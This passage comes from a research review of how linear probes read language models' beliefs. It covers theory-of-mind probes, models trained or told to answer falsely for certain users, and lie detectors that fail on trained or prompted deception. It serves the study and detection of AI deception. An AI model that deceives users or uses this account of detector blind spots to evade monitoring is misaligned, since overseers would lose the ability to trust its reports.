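| Ten random tokens before the statement | Worse | Mostly lower |
| An extra statement taken from another story | Worse | Lower in all Llama-2 models |
| A note that the statement refers to the end of the story | Better | Mostly lower |
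| A sentence giving the protagonist's starting belief | Better | Higher |

Accuracy on the observer's label stayed high throughout, dropping only to about 95% with the extra statement. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that models' representations of an all-knowing perspective are robust, while their representations of other people's beliefs are brittle. The difference could equally come from the labels. Noor's label requires the model to combine two pieces of information and the observer's requires only one, so an extra statement can interfere with Noor's in more ways.

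Either way, if a probe stops detecting a character's belief after ten random tokens, its failure to detect a belief elsewhere is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent that belief.

Steering worked better in this study than in the earlier one. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between right and wrong answers and added it to every token after the prompt. This raised the share of stories with both answers right from 47% to 91% on the chat version of Llama-2-13B. The head-by-head method of Zhu and colleagues reached 59%. The researchers interpret the added direction as representing another agent's perspective being taken. Since it comes from the contrast between right and wrong answers, it could also represent something more general, such as answering the question carefully.

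The models' answers are unstable in similar ways. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open models and found that larger models were more sensitive to what a character had reason to believe, though no model fully accounted for human performance. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) included questions about the character who moves the object and so always knows where it is. Olmo2 13B's answers still shifted with what the other character knew, and with verbs such as "thinks" that leave open whether a belief is true.

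If one character's ignorance affects how the model represents another character, a protagonist probe may be detecting something vaguer than Noor's belief, such as "somebody here is mistaken". An easy test would be to score the statement once as Noor's belief and once as the coworker's.

### How a model looks up what a character believes

None of these probes shows how a model gets from a story to an answer. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains much of that process for very simple stories, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

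The central mechanism is what they call a lookback. The model puts two copies of the same tag in different places, one beside some information it may need later and one at the point where the need arises. Attention then matches the two copies and fetches the information. It works much like a cloakroom ticket. For Carla's cup, the steps are:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for the characters and objects carry tags that record their order. Bob and the jar are first, Carla and the cup second.
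2. In layers 33 to 38, copies of the tags for Carla and the cup sit at the token "coffee", next to a tag that marks coffee as the second drink. This binds character, object and contents together.
3. When the question names Carla and the cup, copies of their tags reach the final token by layer 34. Attention matches them with the copies at "coffee" and retrieves the tag "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
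4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the final token holds that tag but not yet the word.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses the tag to fetch "coffee" itself. This is the answer lookback.

The evidence comes from copying the final token's activations from a second run into the original one. In the second run, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. Copying after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", as expected if the word had already reached the final token. Copying between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied tag meant "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is Bob's beer. This result is hard to explain without some kind of order tag.

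The model uses another lookback when the prompt says whether one character can watch the other. If Bob can see Carla, the model should be able to answer what Bob believes is in the cup. The model gives the sentence about who sees whom its own tag in layers 10 to 23, and between layers 24 and 31 later tokens use that tag to retrieve information about the character being watched. With two characters, Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what this information is, but it is probably Carla's order tag.

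These stories are easier than Noor's in one respect, which is that no character has a false belief. Each character handles a separate object, and someone who hasn't seen what is in a container doesn't know, so "unknown" is the right answer. An appendix extends the analysis to BigToM, where characters do have false beliefs. Each experiment used only 80 stories, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the account covers only cases where the model succeeds.

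For probes, the most important finding is probably that the model seems to assemble a character's belief when a question requires it. Before then, it seems to store tagged pieces rather than a finished fact such as "Carla believes the cup contains coffee". A probe that reads the end of a bare statement, with no question about any character, may therefore detect only some of the pieces. That would fit the weak and unstable results for protagonist labels, although no one has tested this explanation.

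### A shared slot for belief and reality

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, July 2026) tests models on prompts in which a character's belief conflicts with the facts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then fills in the colour after "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is". After "The cup is", which doesn't specify belief or reality, models usually give the real colour.

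They searched for a small set of directions in the activations that they could copy, on their own, from a second prompt to change the answer to that prompt's colour. They found such a set, which they call the value slot. It represents a colour but does not indicate whether anyone believes it or whether it is real. A slot found using only belief questions controlled answers about reality nearly as well, and one found using only reality questions controlled answers about belief. With both transfers taken together, a slot kept 95% of its normal effect in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B.

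A "router" at the end of the question separates the two. To isolate it, Steele and colleagues took a prompt stating a belief about a different object and a third colour, such as green, and copied the activations along a few directions from its last token into "The cup is". The answer changed from red to blue but never to green, so the copied activations carried something closer to "answer from the believer's point of view", not a colour. Another set of directions switched answers from belief to reality. Both sets worked every time, and each had little effect when used to make the opposite switch. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router cut correct answers about beliefs from 96% to zero, and removing the reality router cut correct answers about reality from 100% to 2%.

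A model stores beliefs it has to infer from what a character saw in largely the same slot as beliefs the text states outright, so the lookback could be one way of filling that slot.

The study also shows that a probe can perfectly detect a difference at a token where the mechanism behind the answer does not use it. At the colour word itself, a linear probe on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence, which is unsurprising because the preceding words give it away. But the slot that controls the answer at that same token does not distinguish between the two.

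"Reality" in these prompts is again defined by the text, since the model has no other information about Anna's cup. Steele and colleagues note that their reality readout is close to the truth direction of earlier work, but they did not apply a truth probe. One experiment that would connect the two is to give the model only "Anna believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome", ask what Anna thinks, and switch on the reality router found with coloured cups. If the answer changed to "Paris", the router would give access to the model's stored knowledge as well as to claims in the text, whereas an answer of "Rome" would mean that it only selects between things the prompt has stated.

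*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, suggests that models represent a character's beliefs in much the same way as the contents of a painting, film, memory or hypothetical. For example, a flower can be red in reality but purple in any of these contexts. Directions found for one context largely controlled the others, with transfer scores between 0.71 and 0.89 across three model families. The models tested have only about 3 billion parameters, a size at which the first paper found that models could not reliably keep belief and reality apart, so the result for belief needs repeating on larger models. If it holds up, probes may have trouble distinguishing a belief attributed to a character from other claims in the context.

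### What a user believes

In a conversation with a chatbot, the user is the person whose beliefs matter most. A probe that read both the user's belief about a claim and the model's own would be useful, for example to distinguish a model that gives in to the user from one the user has convinced. Work from 2026 comes close in several ways, but measures something else.

Some of this work concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) had a user make a false claim, receive a correction and push back. Linear probes then classified whether the model's next reply gave in or maintained the correction, with an AUROC of 0.98 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.91 on Llama 3.1 8B. Because the user holds the same false belief in both cases, the probes must distinguish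 the model's responses to that belief rather than the belief itself.

When the user pressed an opinion instead of a factual error, the probe trained on factual errors still reached 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.61 on Llama, so the two cases do not share one signal in every model. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) measures a related quantity in reasoning models. Its probes use the activations at the end of each sentence to predict the logarithm of P(correct answer) / P(user's wrong answer), which shows how strongly the model favors one answer over the other. The ratio only compares answers the model might give, so it would look the same whether the model had changed its mind or was merely being polite.

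*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) presents a method that extracts what a model has inferred about the person it is talking to, including their intentions, and can write a different inference back in. Changing the inferred intent changed whether the model refused the same request. The method reads the model's beliefs about the user, which are different from the user's own beliefs about, say, the Eiffel Tower.

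Some behavioural evidence suggests that models mix up a user's belief with the facts. After a user states a belief, models are worse at confirming that the user holds it if the belief is false. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) reports that reducing one model's attention to the claim while it answered made it better at confirming users' beliefs, but no better at judging whether the claim was true. The claim's content seems to have interfered with a question that was only about the user.

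The three-city design would also work here, with the user in Tomas's place. The user says that the tower is in Lyon and pastes in an article that puts it in Rome, and the probes score Paris, Rome and Lyon before and after the model replies. If the model told the user that the tower is in Lyon but a truth probe still scored Paris highest, that would suggest that the model was only being agreeable.

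## Models trained or told to answer falsely for one speaker or listener

When a chatbot agrees with a user that the Eiffel Tower is in Lyon, it is hard to tell what produced the answer. Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by training or instructing a model to answer correctly when the prompt names one person and wrongly when it names another. They then know both the true answer and the prescribed answer to every question, and can choose questions where the two differ. A probe that follows the truth must disagree with one that follows the prescribed answer on those questions.

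### Alice is right and Bob is wrong

Mallen and colleagues built 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers, on subjects such as world cities, book authors, product reviews, school science and arithmetic. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, which gave them 96 models. Each one learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained the name Bob. (This Alice is unrelated to the film expert in the distractor experiments.)

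Bob's mistakes follow rules that a person might plausibly use. For example, Bob decides whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by whether it lies east of Greenwich. With sums, Bob accepts a result if it is the correct one with its first digit raised by one:

| Sum in the prompt | Answer for Alice | Answer for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 23 + 45 = 68 | True | False |
| 23 + 45 = 78 | False | True |
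| 23 + 45 = 63 | False | False |

Only the first two rows can show which answer a probe follows.

The main experiment trains a linear probe on Alice's prompts and applies it to Bob's. The training data fit both the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give, so the result depends on what the activations contain in Bob's prompts. Mallen and colleagues considered three hypotheses beforehand:

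- **Context-dependent knowledge**: the activations represent only what the character in the prompt would answer, so the truth is not directly readable when Bob is there.
- **Context-independent knowledge**: each character's knowledge is readable whoever the prompt names.
- **The "chameleon" hypothesis**: only the truth, or the view of some typical character, is always present, and the model adjusts its output to suit the context.

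### How much of the gap the probes recovered

To summarise the results, Mallen and colleagues compare each probe with a floor and a ceiling:

share of the gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

All three numbers measure agreement with the truth. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers and tested on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers and tested on Alice's prompts. Both probes use the last layer.

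The best of seven methods, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The AUROC was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. This is 75% of the gap as published, or 76% from the rounded figures here.

These probes were clearly not just reading the prescribed answer. They were not reading the belief of the person in the prompt either, even though the questions in four of the datasets are about what that person thinks ("Does Bob think that …?"). The evidence that they read the model's own belief is weaker. Alice is always right, so a probe for what Alice would say would produce the same results, if her answer can be read from the model's activations on Bob's prompts. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by also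 training the model to make Alice err on one topic, then testing that topic with a probe trained on the others.

Probes trained on Bob's wrong answers did not track the model's output when applied to Alice's prompts either. This fits context-independent knowledge better than the chameleon hypothesis, which predicts that the model would not represent Bob's view in a prompt about Alice. But Bob's rules often use simple features, such as whether a sentence contains "not", which a model may represent whoever is speaking.

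The averages also combine widely different results. In the harder test, the best method recovered 92% of the gap on the hemisphere questions but only 40% on the science questions. On state and provincial capitals, the models had barely learned Bob's errors, so the floor (0.89) was almost as high as the ceiling (0.93) and the share of the gap recovered was meaningless. How the models learned to err also mattered somewhat. Averaged over every model except the largest, the best method recovered 76% of the gap when training changed only a small set of added weights and 69% when it changed all the model's weights.

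Contrast-consistent search (CCS) recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from all the questions, including Bob's. PCA fell from 54% to 36%. This is disappointing because methods that need no labels are meant to be able to learn from questions nobody can label. Mallen and colleagues used Alice's correct labels to decide which group of answers counted as true, so mislabeling the groups is unlikely to explain the drop. A more likely explanation is that agreement with Bob's answer also differs between the two texts of a contrast pair, so a method trained on data that includes Bob's prompts can learn that feature instead of truth.

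Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's prompts without knowing the right answer. Their anomaly detector measured how far a question's probe scores across all layers were from the usual pattern for Alice's easy questions. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many more kinds of detector. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

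### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

Jayabahu studied a simpler game in which truth and prescribed answer are exact opposites for one listener. The system prompt states a secret bit, for instance that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the flag's value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version, the prompt also assigns a letter to each value and changes the letters on every trial, so a probe cannot succeed by tracking one letter. If L stands for 0 and K for 1, the labels are:

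| | User is an ally | User is a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

Some models learned the game through rewards, such as 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 points for deceiving a rival. Others were just told to deceive rivals. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

On ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A truth probe trained only on these trials therefore uses the same activations and labels as a probe trained to detect the prescribed answer, so the two probes are identical. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Testing on more ally trials cannot show whether the probe detects the truth or the prescribed answer.

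On rival trials, the two names give opposite verdicts. AUROC compares each trial labelled 1 with each trial labelled 0. The prescribed answer to a rival is 0 when the bit is 1 and 1 when the bit is 0. Switching from one label to the other therefore swaps the two members of every pair, so each pair that counted as correct now counts as wrong. Ties count as half either way. It follows that

AUROC for the secret bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

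Here is an example with four rival trials and invented scores:

| Trial | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

A truth probe should score trials 1 and 2 above trials 3 and 4. This probe does so in one of the four pairings (trial 2 above trial 3), so its AUROC for truth is 0.25. It ranks the other three pairings correctly for the prescribed answer, so its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.75.

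The same thing happens in the Alice and Bob datasets on questions where the two disagree, because Bob's answer is then always the opposite of the correct one. It can also happen with ordinary true-or-false questions. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to assess statements, telling them to answer correctly, to answer incorrectly, or neither, and trained separate probes for each case. The probes predicted the required "True" or "False" well in all three. But when the models are told to answer incorrectly, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a probe for one gives a probe for the other. The probe's accuracy therefore cannot show whether the model represents the statement's truth or the required answer.

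### Adding rival trials to the training data

Jayabahu's remedy resembles the retraining with opposite-day prompts. The probe learns from ally and rival trials together, always labelled with the secret bit. These are the AUROCs for the secret bit at the last layer, on new rival trials:

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
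| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gives every rival the same value | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, gives every rival the same value | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on both kinds of trial could still read the secret bit perfectly from the same activations, so the 0.006 does not mean that Gemma had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

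The last two rows show that identical labels do not force a probe to reverse. The models in those rows failed to learn the game and told every rival the same value, which was false about half the time. The prescribed answer was still the opposite of the secret bit, so a probe that followed the prescribed answer would have had an AUROC near 0, and one that followed the model's actual answer would have had an AUROC near 0.5. The probes trained on ally trials instead mostly followed the secret bit. In the first three rows, the models almost always gave the prescribed answer, so the data cannot show whether those probes followed the prescribed answer or the answer the model was about to give.

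The experiment did not control for the amount of training data. The mixed probes trained on 700 trials and the ally-only probes on about 350, and the mixed probes also saw labelled examples of the situation in the test. The experiment therefore shows that probes could read the bit, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. A monitor's designer may also have no labelled lies to train on, particularly if nobody has caught the model lying yet.

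### Reading the answer or a copy of the prompt

A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit. A perfect score may only mean that a copy of "set to 1" is still present at the end of the prompt. The mixed probe may therefore be reading a claim stated in the prompt, and the game does not test what the model believes about the world.

Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model has to work out the bit. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the bit is 0. Other prompts reverse the rule or the quantities. As with Noor's belief about the milk, the answer depends on how two facts combine, and a linear probe cannot recover it if the model represents only the two facts separately.

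On an instructed Gemma-2-9B, a mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. At layers 8 and 16, other probes perfectly identified which position held the larger number and the direction of the rule, while a truth probe was still near chance. The activations apparently contained this information before they contained the result, which is evidence against simple copying. A mixed probe trained on two wordings of the task also worked on two new ones, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onwards.

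However, this model played the game badly. In one run, it deceived rivals on 54.5% of trials and gave allies the right answer on 73.3%. Three attempts to use rewards to teach the version with an inferred bit failed. Mixed training had found a direction that worked for both listeners when the bit was stated, but the direction did not transfer reliably to inferred bits. When Jayabahu applied it to inferred bits in a reward-trained Gemma, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes trained on those bits reached 1.000.

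It is also uncertain whether the models use these directions. Steering the reward-trained Gemma along the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In the Alice and Bob models, changing the activations along a probe's direction had relatively little effect in the middle layers, where the probes were most reliable. The effect may be small because the change disrupts all later layers, so this result is not strong evidence that the models don't use the information.

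### Refitted and frozen probes

The figures of 0.080 for a retrained probe and 0.986 for an unchanged one, mentioned in the discussion of historical personas, come from a simpler version of this game without the code letters. Jayabahu wrote 15 instructions telling Llama-3.1-8B how to treat rivals, ranging from a hint that revealing the value might be unwise to a demand to always lie. The model's weights did not change.

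Probes trained separately on each instruction's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which makes it look as if some instructions reversed the model's representation of the truth. A single probe trained with a reference instruction and applied unchanged to the other 14 instructions had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000.

The probes with AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 were both perfect on the held-out ally trials, so their performance on those trials does not explain the difference. How often the model answered falsely does not explain the difference between instructions either. Two instructions led to false answers on 80.3% and 80.5% of rival trials, but their retrained probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080.

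Testing a frozen probe shows whether an old direction still works, while retraining the probe shows whether the information can be found at all. Freezing a probe does not make it a better measure of truth, as the drop to 0.282 on inferred bits shows.

### The two studies compared by layer

At first the studies seem to conflict. Probes trained on Alice's truthful answers mostly kept following the truth when Bob appeared, while probes trained on answers to allies reversed almost completely for rivals. But the first result comes mainly from the middle layers and the second from the last one:

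| | Mallen and colleagues | Jayabahu, models that reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe from truthful prompts, middle layers | Usually follows the truth | Perfect in at least some layers |
| Same probe, late layers | Sometimes follows the output | Follows the prescribed answer |
| Probe that also learns from the falsely answered prompts, last layer | 0.862 | 1.000 |

Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer at which a probe kept 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance. For example, if the best AUROC was 0.90, they used the first layer that reached 0.88. They could apply this rule without labels from Bob's prompts, but they adopted it partly because they had seen probes in later layers do worse on those prompts. In Jayabahu's reward-trained Gemma, which has 42 layers, the ally-only probe still worked at layer 16 and began to fail between layers 24 and 26. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has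 32 layers, it was perfect only in layers 10 to 13.

The last row compares similar probes. The probe for Bob's prompts was trained only on those prompts, with correct labels, and scored 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's prompts. So in both studies the truth was still readable at the end of the model, in a form that a probe trained only on truthful contexts could miss.

This is roughly as expected at the end of a prompt, where the last layers prepare the next token. But the ally-only probes were probably not just reading that token, because the results hardly changed when Jayabahu removed the direction that distinguishes the two possible answer tokens and retrained the probes.

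Reading a middle layer may therefore help with a model that has learned to answer falsely, but it doesn't work in every case. After the chakra conversation, readings had reversed in every layer where facts were readable. In the bracket test by von Klinski and colleagues, the plain-text truth probe gave the higher score to the wrong answer in the right format at layer 18 of 80.

### What a lie detector's score may mark

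By the usual definition, a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. A lie detector based on a truth probe raises an alarm when a reply's truth score is low. This works only if low scores mean that the model does not accept what it has said, and there are at least two other possibilities:

| Why the score might be low | Example | Is the reply a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is not the prescribed one | The correct sum, without the brackets the prompt asked for | No |
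| The reply does not fit the role | A "staunch flat-earther" says that the Earth is round | No |
| The model does not accept the claim | A model says it doesn't know something it does know | Yes |

Under the first two possibilities, a probe can also miss lies, because it may give a high truth score to a falsehood that the instructions or the role call for.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained one of the most widely used detectors. They placed true facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest and trained a probe to identify which instruction the model had received. On separate tests of strategic deception, the probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. They also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work,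 found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold, and got a detection rate of 73.2% after correcting it. The correction does not affect the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

The training labels recorded the instruction, and the inserted facts were true in both cases, so the probe never saw a lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noted themselves that it partly detects whether the scenario has anything to do with deception. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often "told to deceive" and "actually lied" agree when a model answers for itself, on trials where the dishonest instruction calls for a lie. If the model lies on a share h of trials after the honest instruction and a share d after the dishonest one, the two labels agree on

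½ [(1 − h) + d]

of the trials. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% and 68.8% of trials, which gives 78.5%. A perfectly obedient model would give 100%, and the two labels would then be as impossible to tell apart as truth and prescribed answer are with an ally.

In the persona tests by von Klinski and colleagues on Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction-based probe and the probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" had AUROCs of 0.862 and 0.901 when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. That was an ordinary assistant prompt for the factual answers and a persona prompt for the false ones. When factual and false answers both followed the persona prompt, so that the prompt no longer distinguished them, both probes did worse than chance. Much of their apparent success had probably come from recognising the prompt.

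Training on true and false replies to the same prompt avoids this problem but not the others. A probe trained on one such collection, DolusChat, had similar AUROCs on the two persona tests (0.906 and 0.901) but an AUROC of only 0.032 on the bracket test.

Mixed training also requires a choice about how to label the added examples. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person and then labelled true statements as lies, because they went against what the user expected. With these labels, a probe that read only the truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that read only the user's expectation would have an AUROC near 1. Probes trained on plain truths scored about 0.55, close to chance. A probe trained on all their datasets together did well on every dataset, which they take as evidence of a general truth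 direction. But the labels for the dishonest character rewarded the probe for following the user's expectation, so the direction may be closer to the prescribed answer than to the truth. Jayabahu labelled rival trials by the facts, which pushes the probe towards the truth instead.

### Denials of knowledge in Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, tests detectors on lies that models produced themselves. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models, in seven datasets, according to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark sets the threshold so that a probe flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. At that threshold, probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions perform near chance on most of the datasets.

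In the hardest dataset, a model says it does not know the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it does. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B, which read layer 20 of 80, had an AUROC of 0.12 there, so it usually gave the lies higher honesty scores than the honest replies. A probe trained in the same way at the middle layer ranked lies and honest replies well but flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold.

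The wording of the replies complicates these results. In this dataset, 125 of Llama's 139 lies are denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." With the wording held constant, directions taken from the contrast between deceptive and honest personas did no better on Llama at the middle layer than random directions might.

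They had more success with a direction for whether the model knows an answer. They had an AI model, Claude Opus, write 60 questions that the tested model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and put the same denial after each. They used the difference between the average activations for the two sets as the direction. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

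This comes closer to the definition of a lie, because it looks for whether the model knows the answer it claims not to know, rather than whether it is responding in a dishonest manner. But the known and unknowable questions also differed in topic and form, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time. The direction also doesn't cover a model that gives a wrong answer instead of claiming ignorance.

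### Whether trained liars hold the belief they deny

A detector can also fail a test because the answers labeled as lies are not lies. A model trained to say the sky is green might still represent it as blue, might now represent it as green, or might have learned a fixed response without any belief about the sky's color. A truth probe should give the answer a low score only if the model still represents the sky as blue.

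Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to deny. They then trained 13 models of their own, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and kept only examples in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One model reasons that its user is female but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. To test whether the belief extended beyond this trained pattern, they had the model translate sentences into languages such as French, where the grammar can depend on the speaker's gender. On such tests, the Qwen 3.6 models used the gender from training 78% of the time. An earlier model, trained by another group to treat its user as female, still assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

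The detectors did much worse on these models than on models that a prompt had told to lie. The figures are median balanced accuracies, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies left alone:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
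| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the drop for the first probe comes from the threshold, because its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. Training also doesn't fully explain the losses, because the first and third detectors were still near chance when Cooney and colleagues prompted the original models to keep the same secret about gender. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 in that test, so training probably caused its loss.

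A language model that read the written reasoning as well as the replies did best on the models trained to lie, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours it because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed what the model believed. Some selection of this kind is hard to avoid, because researchers have to establish what a model believes before they can show that it is lying. They can only build test cases from lies that some existing method can already expose.

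## Whether a model has beliefs apart from the speakers it simulates

A lie detector can work on a model only if the model has a belief that its lie contradicts. A probe could find "the model's own belief" only if the model had an assessment of the facts that stayed the same whichever speaker it simulates, and if its answers depended on that assessment. Part of the evidence for such an assessment comes from how models learn a truth direction. Nobody labels the training text as true or false, so a model must learn the distinction because it helps predict words.

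### A truthful kind of speaker

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models learn to distinguish true statements from false ones by sorting sources into types. The BBC and the New York Times agree on many facts and write in a similar style, while conspiracy sites share different claims and a different style. Recognising a source's type helps a model predict what comes next. Joshi and colleagues call the type shared by reliable sources a truthful persona, and suggest that a model infers from the prompt whether this persona is speaking and answers accordingly.

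The test used Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, and questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. A linear probe used the activations for the question alone to predict whether the answer would be truthful. It reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances misses against false alarms) of about 65% and beat chance in five of the six largest question categories.

The model has not answered yet at that point, so the probe cannot be reading whether a statement is true. Joshi and colleagues think it reads the question's style or a false assumption in it. For example, "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" invites a conspiracy theorist's reply. But the probe might instead detect which questions are hard for Alpaca. Checking each category of question separately only partly rules this out, because difficulty also varies within categories.

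Next they trained Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. For comparison, they also trained it on untruthful answers and on two ordinary question-answering datasets. These are the shares of truthful answers:

| Training | TruthfulQA, judged by a model | TruthfulQA, judged by people | Other misconceptions, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
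| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Practice at answering questions did not help, so the gain on TruthfulQA comes from something in the truthful answers. But the model may have learned something simpler than a truthful persona. Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so a model could learn to contradict the question. On 83 misconceptions from another collection, truthful training raised the score by only 5 percentage points, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it by 24. These results are better evidence for a general untruthful persona than for a general truthful one.

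To control what the training text contained, the researchers also trained a small network from scratch on equations, each marked with its author. Every operator had two possible interpretations, such as addition and subtraction, and they picked one at random to count as true. In one version, two authors used the true interpretation at least 80% of the time for every operator, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each author was right about different operators, so no author was reliable overall.

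Probes trained on half the operators predicted truthful answers on the other half better when there was a group of reliable authors. With such a group, the network also predicted that a reliable author would be right about an operator that author had not used in the training text. Without one, it predicted that even the most truthful new author would be wrong, because the most similar author in the training text was wrong about that operator.

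The "true" interpretation was chosen at random, which limits what this shows. Swapping the labels would turn the reliable authors into the unreliable ones and leave the equations unchanged. The network had learned that there were two groups of authors, and only the researchers' labels made one group truthful. Andreas's artificial encyclopedia had the same symmetry.

### True statements near other true statements

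*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) breaks the symmetry by making errors random. Each text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, as in "France Paris Italy Rome". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. The texts contain no author names or differences in style, so a network can only tell a correct text from a random one by comparing the first statement with what it has memorised.

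Knowing whether a text is truthful makes the last token easier to predict. If there are very many possible attributes, the saving is

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. This is 1 bit when half the texts are true but only 0.08 bits when 99% are, so a network trained on mostly true text has little to gain. With ρ at 0.99, a one-layer network memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of training. At that stage it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even after a false first statement. A linear probe could separate true from false texts only after about 7,500 batches, and around then the network became less confident after false statements. With only true texts, the separation never appeared in this network, although it did in a simpler one with fixed attention.

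The simpler network shows how the separation works. A subject subtracts itself from the running total and adds its memorised attribute. An attribute subtracts itself and adds the subject it belongs to. With all the weights set to 1, the two kinds of statement give

- France, Paris: −France + Paris − Paris + France = 0
- France, Rome: −France + Paris − Rome + Italy, which has a squared length of 4.

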